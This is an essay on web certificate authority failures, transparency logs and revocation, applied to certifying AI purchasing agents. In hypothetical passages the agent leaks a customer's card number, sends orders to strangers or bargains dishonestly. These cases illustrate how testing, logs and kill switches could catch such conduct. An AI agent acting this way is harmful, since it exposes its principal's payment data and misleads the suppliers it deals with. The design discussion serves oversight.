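A testing laboratory would be in the same position if a thief stole its key, unless it could show which agents it had tested. It should therefore keep its test records on separate machines, where a thief with access to the signing system could not alter them. The supplier could then ask whether the laboratory had ever tested company X's agent.

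### What DigiNotar's auditors missed

DigiNotar's last audit report before the break-in was dated March 2011, three months earlier. Yet Prins found that one weak password gave access to all the CA servers, that the public web servers ran outdated software, and that none of the servers he examined had antivirus protection. The CA servers were in a physically well-protected room, but the intruder could reach them over the network.

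Dirkx found that the Dutch authorities relied heavily on the auditor. They paid little attention to whether an audit had examined the technical systems or mainly the management procedures, and the audits were always announced in advance. The telecoms regulator usually asked for each year's report around August, so it had not yet seen the latest one when the crisis began.

The campaign group Access Now argued in *Weakest Link in the Chain* that "a simple security audit" would quickly have exposed the weaknesses. That is easy to believe of the outdated software, but DigiNotar had passed audits, so requiring them was evidently not enough.

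After the DigiNotar scandal, Schultze (2011) asked on a Mozilla forum, in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, whether Mozilla would still accept reports from DigiNotar's auditor. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, gave three possible explanations for the failure, each with a different remedy. If the audit criteria didn't cover such faults, the criteria should be improved. If DigiNotar hid the faults, there should be penalties for lying to auditors. If the auditor did a bad job, a different auditor was needed. A participant who had worked as an auditor doubted that Mozilla could ever find out which explanation was right, because auditors would have a plausible account ready and outsiders could not test it.

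Schultze suggested requiring more than a one-page statement from auditors, which Mozilla's new rule on detailed audit reports will finally do.

Lucas Adamski proposed in the same discussion that Mozilla suspend any auditor whose client passed an audit and was then compromised. The suspension would last six months the first time, a year the second and for life the third. This would give auditors a strong reason to audit more carefully, but it would punish bad luck as well as bad work. An auditor with fifty clients would probably reach the third incident long before an equally careful one with five. A laboratory that lost its accreditation after any certified agent leaked would face the same problem, and might refuse to test agents with difficult jobs.

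### Symantec and phased distrust

Symantec, a large American security company whose certificate brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL, misissued certificates without any intruder being involved. Browser makers had already dealt with one set of these in 2015, and Google's Chrome team began investigating another in January 2017. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the team's proposed response, describes how the known number of misissued certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000, issued over several years, as Symantec answered successive questions.

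Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates "without the appropriate or necessary oversight", in Google's words, quoted in gHacks' *Google*. The figure of 30,000 counts how many times browsers had relied on checks that nobody could vouch for. It is not a count of impostors, since many of the websites may well have belonged to the people named in their certificates.

The yearly audits that CAs already had to undergo had not stopped this. Several had taken place before Google's questions revealed the scale of the problem. An audit of the company that holds the key can easily miss what its partners do, unless the auditor also visits the partners and repeats some of their checks. The same would be true of a laboratory that hired contractors to run its simulated purchases and signed their results without checking them.

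Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a very large number of websites whose owners had done nothing wrong. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) instead gave them time to move. The final plan was considerably milder than Google's first proposal, as Böck (2017), in *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*, observed. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Chrome carried it out in steps, an approach known as phased distrust:

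1. Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Independently run CAs could issue new ones for Symantec's customers.
2. In April 2018 Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before 1 June 2016, which Google considered the most at risk.
3. In October 2018 Chrome 70 rejected the rest.

Mozilla adopted nearly the same dates for Firefox. This made the threat more credible, because a website owner could not avoid the deadline by telling visitors to use another browser. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert in the summer of 2017, before the first step took effect.

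The delay left visitors at risk because a false certificate issued in 2017 could have kept working in Chrome until October 2018. Google accepted that risk because most of the certificates were probably correct, there was no sign that an intruder held the signing keys, and Chrome would stop trusting the oldest and most doubtful certificates first. These reasons would not have justified a similar delay for DigiNotar.

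### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Two certificate authorities lost Chrome's trust in 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google cited "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year rather than any single disaster, and concluded that the companies' public incident reports had not led to measurable progress.

*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary on the decision, describes how such a pattern usually looks. A CA blames an incident on a bug or a missed review without asking why its systems allowed it. It then repeats the mistake, or promises an improvement it does not deliver. Some CAs argue that breaking a rule they had agreed to follow did not matter for security. The commentary describes CAs in general and does not document these failings at Chunghwa or Netlock, so it is better evidence of how browser makers think than of what the two companies did.

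Both companies needed yearly audits to stay on Chrome's list. An auditor checks whether a CA met a set of criteria during the year, and a CA can fix each fault in time for the next report without learning much from it. Google found its evidence in the CAs' own accounts of their errors and in their failures to do what they had promised.

This approach could work well for laboratories that test agents, because it does not require anyone to find a leak. Suppose a laboratory admits that its scenarios lacked a common trick, promises to add it by March and still hasn't added it by September. A platform could remove the laboratory on that evidence, before anyone knows whether a certified agent has leaked a card number. But this would require laboratories to report their errors in public, and a platform that punished every report would soon receive very few. Root programs handle this by expecting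 some errors and judging CAs largely on how they respond.

### The allegations against Delve

A recent dispute over companies' security certificates shows how hard it can be to establish who skipped a check. Delve, an American start-up, sells software to automate compliance work. Its customers want documents such as a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a company's security controls, to reassure their own customers.

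In March 2026 the anonymous DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that Delve fabricated evidence and that web pages it hosted for clients listed security measures nobody had put in place. The allegations were based partly on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve was also accused of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers and repeats its claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

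Delve denied the allegations. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), it said that it is not an auditor and has "never signed an audit report", and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final documents. Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. By early April, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, had parted ways, Infinity Compliance reports.

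Both of Delve's answers deserve some weight. Auditors do use templates, so identical descriptions of a procedure prove little, though identical findings about companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. If Delve only collected evidence and drafted text, the auditors who signed were responsible for checking it. But if the allegations are true, that division of labour let Delve and the auditors blame each other, while customers of Delve's clients saw a signature and assumed that someone had checked the work.

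Agent certificates could easily be produced the same way. A software platform might run the simulated purchases, score them and draft the certificate, and the laboratory would only sign it. The supplier would then need to know who ran the tests and whether the laboratory repeated any of them. This also matters to Company X, because IANS warns that liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it.

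Individual customers could hardly have noticed that hundreds of reports looked alike, because they would normally see only their own. Someone who could compare a laboratory's certificates might notice, for example, that forty different agents had the same three failures in the same order.

### Stolen chip keys and broken algorithms

In hardware attestation, the chip maker acts as certifier by signing the keys inside its chips with its own key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. With such a key, an operator could answer with a cheaper model and sign a false report that model M was running in protected memory.

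If the thief has only one chip's key, the maker can tell verifiers to reject that key. If the same weakness affects every chip of a generation, the supplier faces the problem that DigiNotar's customers had, because genuine and forged reports look alike. Honest operators might then have to install new software or buy new hardware before anyone could rely on their reports again. A supplier with a lot at stake could require a second kind of evidence, such as a replay of a few answers, so that a stolen key alone would not be enough to pass the check.

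A failure of the signature algorithm itself would be worse still. If an attacker could produce valid signatures without the private key, he could sign in the name of any certifier that used the algorithm, without breaking into anything. Removing one certifier or moving to another that used the same algorithm would not help.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would let an attacker forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most certificates use today. NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist such attacks.

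Certifiers of agents should plan ahead for a change of signature algorithm. A laboratory could sign each certificate twice, once with an established algorithm and once with a post-quantum one, and tell suppliers to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. A laboratory's key is fairly easy to replace, but a signing key built into a chip may be much harder, so company X should ask about this before it buys hardware it expects to use for ten years.

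If the algorithm were broken, old certificates would also come into doubt. A forger could write a test report and date it to the previous year, when the algorithm was still sound, so the date inside a report would not prove when it was written. A laboratory could protect its genuine reports by recording them, before any break, somewhere that a forger could not alter.

### What happens to honest agents

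When a supplier stops accepting a laboratory's certificates, an honest maker's agent loses its certification along with a careless maker's. The honest maker's agent still behaves as it did before, but the supplier no longer has a good reason to believe the evidence about it.

Website owners in this position need to replace their certificates in time, which is fairly simple. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) told them how to check whether they were affected and warned that their sites would break if they missed the deadline. Google later continued to trust certificates that Chunghwa and Netlock had issued by the end of July 2025. It dated them by a timestamp from a public log, so the CAs could not extend the deadline by backdating. A customer could buy one more certificate before the deadline, but Google pointed out that this would only postpone the switch to another CA.

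Company X needs new tests to replace its certificate. Suppose the laboratory had 300 customers, the remaining laboratories can together test 20 agents at a time, and each full set of tests takes three weeks, as the original did. The last customer would wait 45 weeks. A platform that rejected all 300 certificates immediately would stop a lot of honest business, but accepting them all for 45 weeks would mean relying on a laboratory it had just found untrustworthy.

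A provisional certificate with a weaker claim could shorten the wait. At the original pace, another laboratory could run 300 simulated purchases with an agent in about a day, and finding no leaks would rule out a leak rate above 1% in situations like those tested. The remaining laboratories could check all 300 agents this way in 15 days. Until the full tests were finished, suppliers could limit the size of these agents' orders or ask for payment in advance.

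The time honest customers should get depends on what went wrong. If the laboratory skipped some tests during a known period, a platform can reject the certificates from that period and give customers with other certificates longer. If one set of scenarios missed an important trick, the remaining laboratories can test for that trick alone. If a thief had the signing key, the platform may have to reject every certificate it cannot match to independent records, because the thief could have put any date on a forgery.

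The Dutch government discovered how disruptive that can be. According to Dirkx, the government did not know how many DigiNotar certificates each public body used, or for which tasks, and it persuaded Microsoft to delay an update in the Netherlands by a week to gain time. After most of the other DigiNotar certificates had gone, the tax administration kept some of its own in use with extra security measures, because it judged the remaining risk to be minimal. Company X could prepare by listing which suppliers and payment services rely on each of its agent's certificates, and by having a second laboratory test the agent in advance.

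## Public logs of certificates

After the break-in at DigiNotar, nobody could be sure they had found every false certificate. The incident led engineers to design Certificate Transparency, in which CAs enter their certificates in public logs run by several organisations. Entries can be added to a transparency log, but nobody can remove or alter one unnoticed.

### How a certificate gets into a log

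Suppose shop.example needs a new certificate. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The CA checks that the shop controls the domain, then sends a preliminary version of the certificate to one or more logs.
2. Each log confirms that the submission leads back to a trust anchor it accepts, which keeps out junk. It returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
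3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. A customer's browser looks for the timestamps and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
5. Monitors, meaning people or programs that read a log in search of entries that should not be there, download every new entry. The shop, or a service it uses, looks for certificates for shop.example that the shop never requested.

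A certificate works as soon as the CA signs it. If a log can take up to 24 hours to add an entry, and readers may be served a copy that is up to 24 hours old, a false certificate could be in use for 48 hours before any monitor could see it. To stop the attack, the shop then has to notice the entry and ask the CA to revoke the certificate, and Laurie and colleagues point out that the CA might refuse.

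### A tree with eight entries

A log may hold a billion certificates, and nobody wants to download them all to find out whether one is there. Logs solve this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For a log with eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
            1-4              5-8
           /   \            /   \
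        1-2     3-4      5-6     7-8
        / \     / \      / \     / \
       1   2   3   4    5   6   7   8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the eight entries. The log joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result to get the hash marked "1-2". It repeats this for each pair, level by level, until only one hash, the root, remains. The root therefore depends on every character of every entry. The log signs the root together with the number of entries.

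To prove that entry 6 is present, the log supplies hashes 5, 7-8 and 1-4. The reader hashes the certificate to get 6, combines it with 5 to get 5-6, combines that with 7-8 to get 5-8, and finally combines that with 1-4. If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the tree. With a sound hash function, nobody can find three hashes that lead from a missing certificate to the same root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a log with a billion entries needs 30 hashes. At the usual 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes.

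A similar proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The log supplies the hashes 1-4, 5-6 and 7-8, and the monitor makes two calculations:

- Combining 1-4 with 5-6 must give the old root.
- Combining 5-6 with 7-8, and then 1-4 with the result, must give the new root.

Both calculations use the same two hashes for the first six entries, so at least one would fail if the log had dropped or changed any of those entries. For a log of a billion entries, this proof takes at most 31 hashes.

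### Two histories

A dishonest log operator could get around both proofs by keeping two trees. The operator shows one, which contains a false certificate for shop.example, only to the customers under attack. Everyone else, including the shop, sees a tree without that certificate. Both trees grow properly, so every proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues conclude that relying parties have to treat each log as a trusted third party, even though the system was meant to reduce the need for trust.

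Readers can catch a cheating log operator by comparing the roots they have received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries are proof of cheating that the operator can't deny. But readers need a way to exchange roots, which the specification leaves to later work. A browser could also ask the log directly for proof that a certificate is present, but this would reveal to the operator which website the user was visiting.

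According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs. A CA that wanted to hide a certificate would therefore need two dishonestly run logs.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare wrote that account after an embarrassing discovery about its own address, 1.1.1.1. Millions of devices use the service there to translate domain names into network addresses. An impostor who had a valid certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept the traffic would be able to see which sites people looked up and send back false answers.

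Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina revoked five of them within about half an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. All twelve were in public logs. The first public report that Cloudflare lists appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, over 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

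Cloudflare then missed two warnings sent through its programme for reporting security flaws, because staff misjudged them. On 3 September its team noticed a third, on a public mailing list, and within an hour and a half it had used the logs to identify nine of the certificates. *Incident Report*, a post in a public forum, also used the logs as evidence, linking to individual entries and naming the rules they appeared to break.

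Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, estimated that Fina accounted for less than 0.00002% of all certificates and had about 201 unexpired ones. Google's rule that a CA's value to users must exceed its risk seems well suited to such a case.

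Cloudflare had little excuse for its failure, since it operates logs and runs a monitoring service for its customers. It gave three reasons. First, the service did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Second, Cloudflare had so many legitimate certificates that staff could not review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because too many of them were about legitimate certificates.

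The discovery was also lucky, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 to look up domain names do not, so the certificates would still have worked in those programs.

Only Cloudflare could be certain that the entries were false, because only it knew which certificates it had requested. Some outsiders might have suspected a problem, since the entries named an invented company called "TEST D.D." and domains that nobody had registered. A log therefore works if someone who can recognise a false entry reads it.

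### Who could recognise a false entry about an agent

The purchasing agent's owner, maker and testing laboratory can each recognize some false entries in the log. Company X knows which agents it owns, so it can spot a certificate that gives its name to a stranger's agent. The agent's maker can spot a certificate for a version it never released. The testing laboratory can look for certificates under its own name that match none of its test records, so it would probably discover a stolen signing key much sooner than DigiNotar's customers did.

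Nobody can verify an entry that puts the agent's leak rate below 0.06% just by reading the log, because nobody knows the true rate to compare it with. Checking it would require new evidence, which a second laboratory could produce by repeating the tests.

Reading the log can still expose some bad work, because a monitor sees many certificates at once and could spot test results copied from one agent to another. But to judge whether a laboratory had passed too many bad agents, monitors would also need to know how many it had tested, and a log of only certificates leaves out the agents that failed.

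### What a useful log would hold

Suppose the laboratory's log contained the following entries about the purchasing agent:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | The laboratory announces a test of version 3.1, with hashes of the agent's configuration and the test scenarios |
| 30 October | Version 3.1 disclosed the card number in 41 of 5,000 purchases, and the laboratory issues no certificate |
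| 2 November | The laboratory announces a test of version 3.2, with a new sample of scenarios |
| 20 November | Version 3.2 disclosed nothing, and the laboratory signs the exact claim, with its limits and a description of the method |
| 4 February 2027 | Company X reports three leaks on ordinary orders in January |
| 8 February | The laboratory withdraws the certificate |

A supplier that received only the certificate would see the fourth entry. With the log, it would also learn that the previous version had failed badly and that the new one did worse in use than in the tests.

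A maker could submit twenty leaky versions and show suppliers only the one that passed by luck. If the laboratory has to log each test before it starts, suppliers will see twenty announcements and one pass. Certificate Transparency already uses this order, since the CA shows the log what it is about to sign. A maker could still practice privately, but this would do little harm because the official test draws new scenarios and good luck doesn't carry over. However, a laboratory that wanted to help its customer could run the official test secretly first and announce it only after a clean result.

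Incident reports are harder to screen. A log of web certificates can reject junk automatically by checking for an accepted signature, but no such check can tell a real leak from one a competitor made up. The log could require an identified company to sign each report and let the agent's maker add a reply, but it would still prove only who made the accusation and roughly when.

The log would also protect old reports if somebody later broke the laboratory's signature algorithm. A forger still could not insert a backdated report into a tree whose root many people had already saved, because breaking the signature algorithm would not by itself break the hash function that secures the tree.

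### Drafts of logs for agents

Raza Sharif, who wrote the certificate format with trust levels from 0 to 4, also proposes "Agent Transparency Logs", modelled closely on the web's certificate logs, in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026). Under this proposal, a CA must submit each agent's certificate to at least one log before issuing it, and the log's operator must be independent of the CAs. For sensitive operations, relying parties should ask for timestamps from two logs. Companies should monitor the logs for agents that falsely claim to belong to them, bulk registrations from unknown CAs, and trust scores higher than their own policies allow.

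The number of log entries could be a problem. Certificates in this draft last an hour by default, and agents should renew them after half an hour, so an agent that runs all day would generate 48 entries. A company with a thousand such agents would generate 48,000 a day and could easily end up, like Cloudflare, with more alerts than its staff can read.

The trust score, from 0 to 100, comes closest to a claim about behaviour. It is based partly on where the agent came from and partly on reports from companies that have dealt with it. A successful operation adds up to two points, a policy violation removes 10 to 25, and a security incident resets the score to zero. The certificate contains the score but not the reports behind it, so a monitor can't recalculate it from the log. The reports can also be wrong in the agent's favour. If the purchasing agent placed a correct order but leaked the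 card number to someone else, the supplier would report a success. Sharif puts weaknesses of the underlying model, such as prompt injection, outside the draft's scope because the draft provides "identity and trust, not model safety".

Other drafts would log what agents do. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing records capture isolated events without connecting them to what the user wanted and authorised. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) asks whether an agent's recorded output faithfully represents its behaviour. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent can't forge its own history. The platform could still forge it, though, and company X's supplier may have no more reason to trust the platform than to trust company X. The IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026)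 therefore adds witnesses who countersign each agent's log. It says that no deployed standard lets a relying party verify an agent's claimed history without trusting the agent's operator or platform.

A log of actions would supply part of the missing record of what the agent actually did. Company X knows which orders it wanted, so it could compare them with the orders in the log and notice the toner that went to a stranger. Dishonest bargaining would be harder to detect, because somebody would have to read the messages and find out whether the competitor's lower offer existed. Append-only storage prevents later tampering, but an action that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry to protect.

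A plain registry is the simplest alternative to a log. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry of security assessments, which includes AIUC-1. A registry's operator can correct an entry or delete private information, neither of which is easy in a log.

| | Agent Transparency Log | Log of actions | Plain registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Certificates issued to agents | What an agent did | Companies or products with a certificate |
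| Can the operator quietly remove an entry? | Not if readers compare roots | Not if independent witnesses keep roots | Yes |
| Who can recognise a false entry? | The company it names | The agent's user, for some actions | The company it names |
| What is missing | Test results and failures | Anything that bypassed the recorder | The history, unless somebody saves old copies |

A registry with a public history of changes might be enough for a scheme with a few dozen certificates, especially if several organisations saved copies. A full transparency log becomes worthwhile when the operator could gain from quietly deleting an entry. A certifier that publishes its own list has that incentive whenever an agent it certified turns out not to behave as claimed.

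### Secrets in a public log

Public logs of web certificates have already revealed information that their users wanted to keep private. Laurie and colleagues warn that an attacker can use the logs to discover domain names that would otherwise be hard to find, and that a name may show which software a company runs. Logs of agent certificates could reveal more. Sharif notes that an agent's name may expose a company's structure and recommends meaningless identifiers, but the log would still publish each agent's capabilities and trust score. A company may not want its competitors to learn that it has just given an agent authority to negotiate large contracts.

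Makers will also object that a full list of tools and instructions is a trade secret. The log can hold a hash of the list instead, and the maker can show the list to any supplier that needs it. The supplier then hashes what it received and compares the result with the log. The maker should add a long random string before hashing, because outsiders can guess short or predictable entries. For instance, a price below $1,000 has only 100,000 possible values, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly.

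The same method makes logs of actions more acceptable. Company X could keep the entries private and publish only the root of the tree each day. In a dispute over one order, the company could show the arbitrator that order's entry and a short proof that it had been in the log since the day of the order, without revealing any other business. However, outsiders couldn't monitor the log at all.

If the test scenarios were published, makers could train their agents on them, and fraudsters could learn which tricks had worked. A laboratory could log a hash of the scenarios before the test and release the scenarios after it had stopped using them. This would prove that it had not swapped in easier ones after seeing the results. Until the release, though, the public couldn't tell whether the scenarios were too easy, so another laboratory would have to examine them in confidence. The maker would also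 need time to fix a newly discovered weakness before the details became public.

These objections justify hiding many details, but not the number of attempts, the result of each one or the fact that a laboratory has withdrawn a certificate. A maker may dislike publishing a failure, but a failure isn't a trade secret the way a list of instructions is.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

On the web, logging is about to become part of issuing a certificate. The immediate reason is the size of post-quantum signatures. A compact signature today takes 64 bytes, while one made with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-44 takes 2,420. A logged certificate needs at least three signatures, one from the CA and two from logs, so with ML-DSA-44 every new connection would have to carry at least 7,260 bytes of signatures.

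Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, reverse the usual order. The CA no longer signs a certificate and sends it to a log:

1. The CA checks the applicant as before, then adds an entry to a log of its own.
2. It signs the current state of the log, and this one signature certifies every entry in it.
3. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the log has only grown, and add their own signatures. Some also keep a full copy.
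4. The website's certificate consists of its entry, a proof that the entry is in the tree, and the signatures on the tree.

A browser that updates regularly doesn't need the signatures in each connection. Its maker sends it recent hashes from the logs in the background, so the website only has to supply its entry and the short chain of hashes.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says a CA cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. A CA could in fact sign a secret version of its log, but a browser that requires cosigners would reject it. A CA could still deceive some browsers by showing different trees to different cosigners, so if a browser accepts any one of three cosigners, monitors have to compare the trees shown to all three. Monitors save effort elsewhere, because each entry appears in only one CA's log and they need to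 download it only once. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the design does not prevent unauthorised certificates. Fina's would have been in the tree, but somebody at Cloudflare would still have had to look for them.

Google has been testing the design with Cloudflare and plans to admit the first operators in early 2027 and other CAs in the third quarter. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple has also committed to these certificates, with rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity. Cloudflare intends to issue them from early 2027, according to *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026). On 3 December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for switching fully to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research had made the switch more urgent. Feisty Duck's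 *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* calls the transition a massive effort that will leave the web with two systems for issuing certificates.

A laboratory that signs a few hundred certificates a year doesn't need to save bytes, but it could adopt the same order of work. A supplier would accept its certificate only with proof that the entry was in the log and with signatures from, say, a payment network and a rival laboratory. The rule on deleting entries would need to change, because Benjamin and colleagues let CAs delete them some time after they expire, perhaps six months, and a supplier judging a laboratory's record would want to see many years of it.

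Google is also exploring publishing the evidence that an applicant controlled a domain, so that anyone could repeat the CA's check. It hopes that continuous public monitoring of this kind could eventually replace yearly audits. A laboratory could similarly publish all 5,000 transcripts of its simulated purchases once it had retired the scenarios. The card numbers are invented, so publishing them would put no one's money at risk. Anyone could search the transcripts for the card number, and a reader who found it in a message to a stranger would have caught a false entry without knowing anything else about the agent.

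## Expiry and revocation

Revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, works only if the people who rely on the certificate learn of it. When the laboratory withdraws the purchasing agent's certificate on 8 February, the agent still holds a copy with a valid signature and an expiry date that may be months away. A supplier that checks only the signature and expiry date will go on accepting it.

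### Lists, queries and missing answers

CAs on the web traditionally announce revocations in two ways. One is a revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of the certificates the CA has withdrawn. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the common rules for website certificates, require a CA to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. A browser can download the list and look for the certificate it has just received, but most entries on a large CA's list will be for other sites.

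The other way is a status query, in which the browser asks the CA's server about a single certificate and gets a short signed answer. The standard for these queries is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The query slows the page down and reveals to the CA which site the visitor is opening. A website can avoid both problems by fetching a recent answer itself and sending it with the certificate, a practice called stapling.

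A browser that asks a CA whether a certificate has been revoked sometimes gets no answer, because the server is down or somebody has blocked the connection. The browser then has to refuse the certificate or accept it, and browsers have mostly chosen to accept. Refusing would mean that one broken server at a CA can make thousands of working websites unreachable, and an attacker can cause the same outage by flooding the server with traffic. But accepting means the check does little against the people it was meant to stop, since an attacker who controls a café's wireless network and has stolen a bank's key can block the query.

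In 2025 Firefox adopted a method that largely avoids this choice on desktop computers. Mozilla combines the CAs' lists with the public logs and regularly sends each browser a compressed record of which certificates are still good, so the browser has the answer before it opens the site. A laboratory that certifies agents wouldn't need the compression, because a list of a few hundred withdrawn certificates takes up a few kilobytes. The supplier could fetch the list every hour and turn all agents away only if its latest copy was more than a day old.

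Under Sharif's draft certificate format, a supplier should ask the CA about an agent's certificate status at every interaction, and the CA should update its answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. If any check fails, the supplier must reject the request. Refusing is easier to justify for an order of toner than for a web page, because the order can usually wait. But constant queries would show the CA which suppliers company X buys from and how often, unless the agent staples the CA's answer to its request.

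The draft also includes an optional "kill switch", a web address where someone with the right credentials can send a signed order to stop the agent. The platform that runs the agent must halt it immediately, and the agent needs a new certificate before it can work again. If the address stops responding, the platform must treat the agent as revoked, so an attacker can't keep a rogue agent running by blocking the order. However, anyone who can take the address offline can also stop an agent that is behaving properly.

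### Shorter lifetimes on the web

Software can check an expiry date with only a clock, without contacting a server or being told that something has gone wrong. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to rely much more on expiry. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records what was true when it was issued and becomes less likely to be accurate over time. It adds that revocation services do not adequately protect people at the scale of today's internet, whereas expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour, as did 25 certificate authorities. Five certificate authorities abstained and none voted against.

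Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce how long a thief can use a stolen key. Suppose every browser ignores revocation, and a thief steals the key on day *t* of a certificate's *L*-day lifetime. The thief can use the certificate for another *L* − *t* days, which averages *L*/2 if the theft is equally likely at any time in that lifetime.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Average time left to a thief | Oldest domain check a CA may reuse |
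|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 10 days |

If a certificate lasted one day, someone who stole its key could misuse it for 12 hours on average. Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days by default, and customers can choose six days instead, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026). Let's Encrypt will cut its maximum to 45 days by February 2028. The CA/Browser Forum's rules no longer require certificate authorities to support revocation for the shortest-lived certificates.

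The last column of the table shows how long a CA can reuse a check of who controls a domain before it must check again. Under the old limits, a CA could use a 398-day-old check to issue a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so a browser could have been relying on a check made 796 days earlier. From 2029, the check can be at most 57 days old. Without the limit on reuse, a CA could issue a new certificate every 47 days based on the same old check.

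### DigiCert's five days

Shorter lifetimes also leave a CA with fewer certificates to revoke when it discovers its own mistake. In July 2024 the American CA DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore from the random value that some applicants put in their DNS records to prove they controlled a domain. DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke the certificates because it had not done the check as the rules required, even though the omission didn't mean that any applicant was an impostor. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to about 6,800 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

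According to Rowley's (2024) public incident report, *DigiCert*, the company alerted its customers on the evening of 29 July. Many did not see the message in time, and some took it for phishing. Most had no software to replace certificates automatically, and some that did still needed more than a day. One customer, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary court order against the revocation. DigiCert then gave all customers up to five days. It had meant to reserve the extra time for exceptional circumstances, but so many customers claimed them that its staff could not review the claims before the new deadline.

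Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions to the Forum's rules, but that this delay alone would not lead to punishment. A participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told its customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and left no time for a lawsuit, but an underscore error would then have interrupted services at customers that DigiCert (2024) described as operators of critical infrastructure.

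CAs must now have a plan for mass revocation and rehearse it every year. A testing laboratory should have one too, with up-to-date contact details for every agent maker, because a fault in one set of scenarios could affect all its certificates at once. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team suggested that proving control of a domain by three methods could make mass revocations rarer, because the CA might not need to revoke if one method later turned out to be flawed. Similarly, a certificate based on scenarios from two independent teams could survive a fault in one team's scenarios, though its claim would be somewhat weaker.

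A supplier should also be able to tell whether a laboratory withdrew a certificate because of a clerical error or because the agent leaked card numbers. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, proposed a similar distinction for the web, sorting revocations into key problems, identity problems and administrative corrections, and placed many mass revocations in the last group.

### What should end an agent's certificate

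An agent's certificate can become unreliable for more reasons than a website's, and different people would find out.

| What happened | Who is likely to notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's key | Company X, from orders it did not place | Hours to weeks |
| Somebody changed the tools or instructions | Software that compares configuration hashes | At the next request |
| The provider replaced the model | The provider, and others only with attestation or replay | Immediately, or perhaps never |
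| The agent failed a retest | The laboratory | At the end of the next test |
| The agent caused harm | Company X, its bank or a supplier | Days to years, or never |
| A platform stopped trusting the laboratory | The platform | Immediately, though the fault may be old |

The web's rules handle only stolen keys well. A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that the certificate's key is compromised, and the key's owner has a strong incentive to supply that evidence.

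Retests are slow by comparison. Suppose the laboratory retests the agent every 90 days, and the agent starts to leak at a random moment between tests. On average, 45 days pass before the next test begins, and the test takes another three weeks. Company X would place about 440 orders in those 66 days. If the agent leaked in 1% of them, it would give away the card number four or five times before the laboratory withdrew the certificate.

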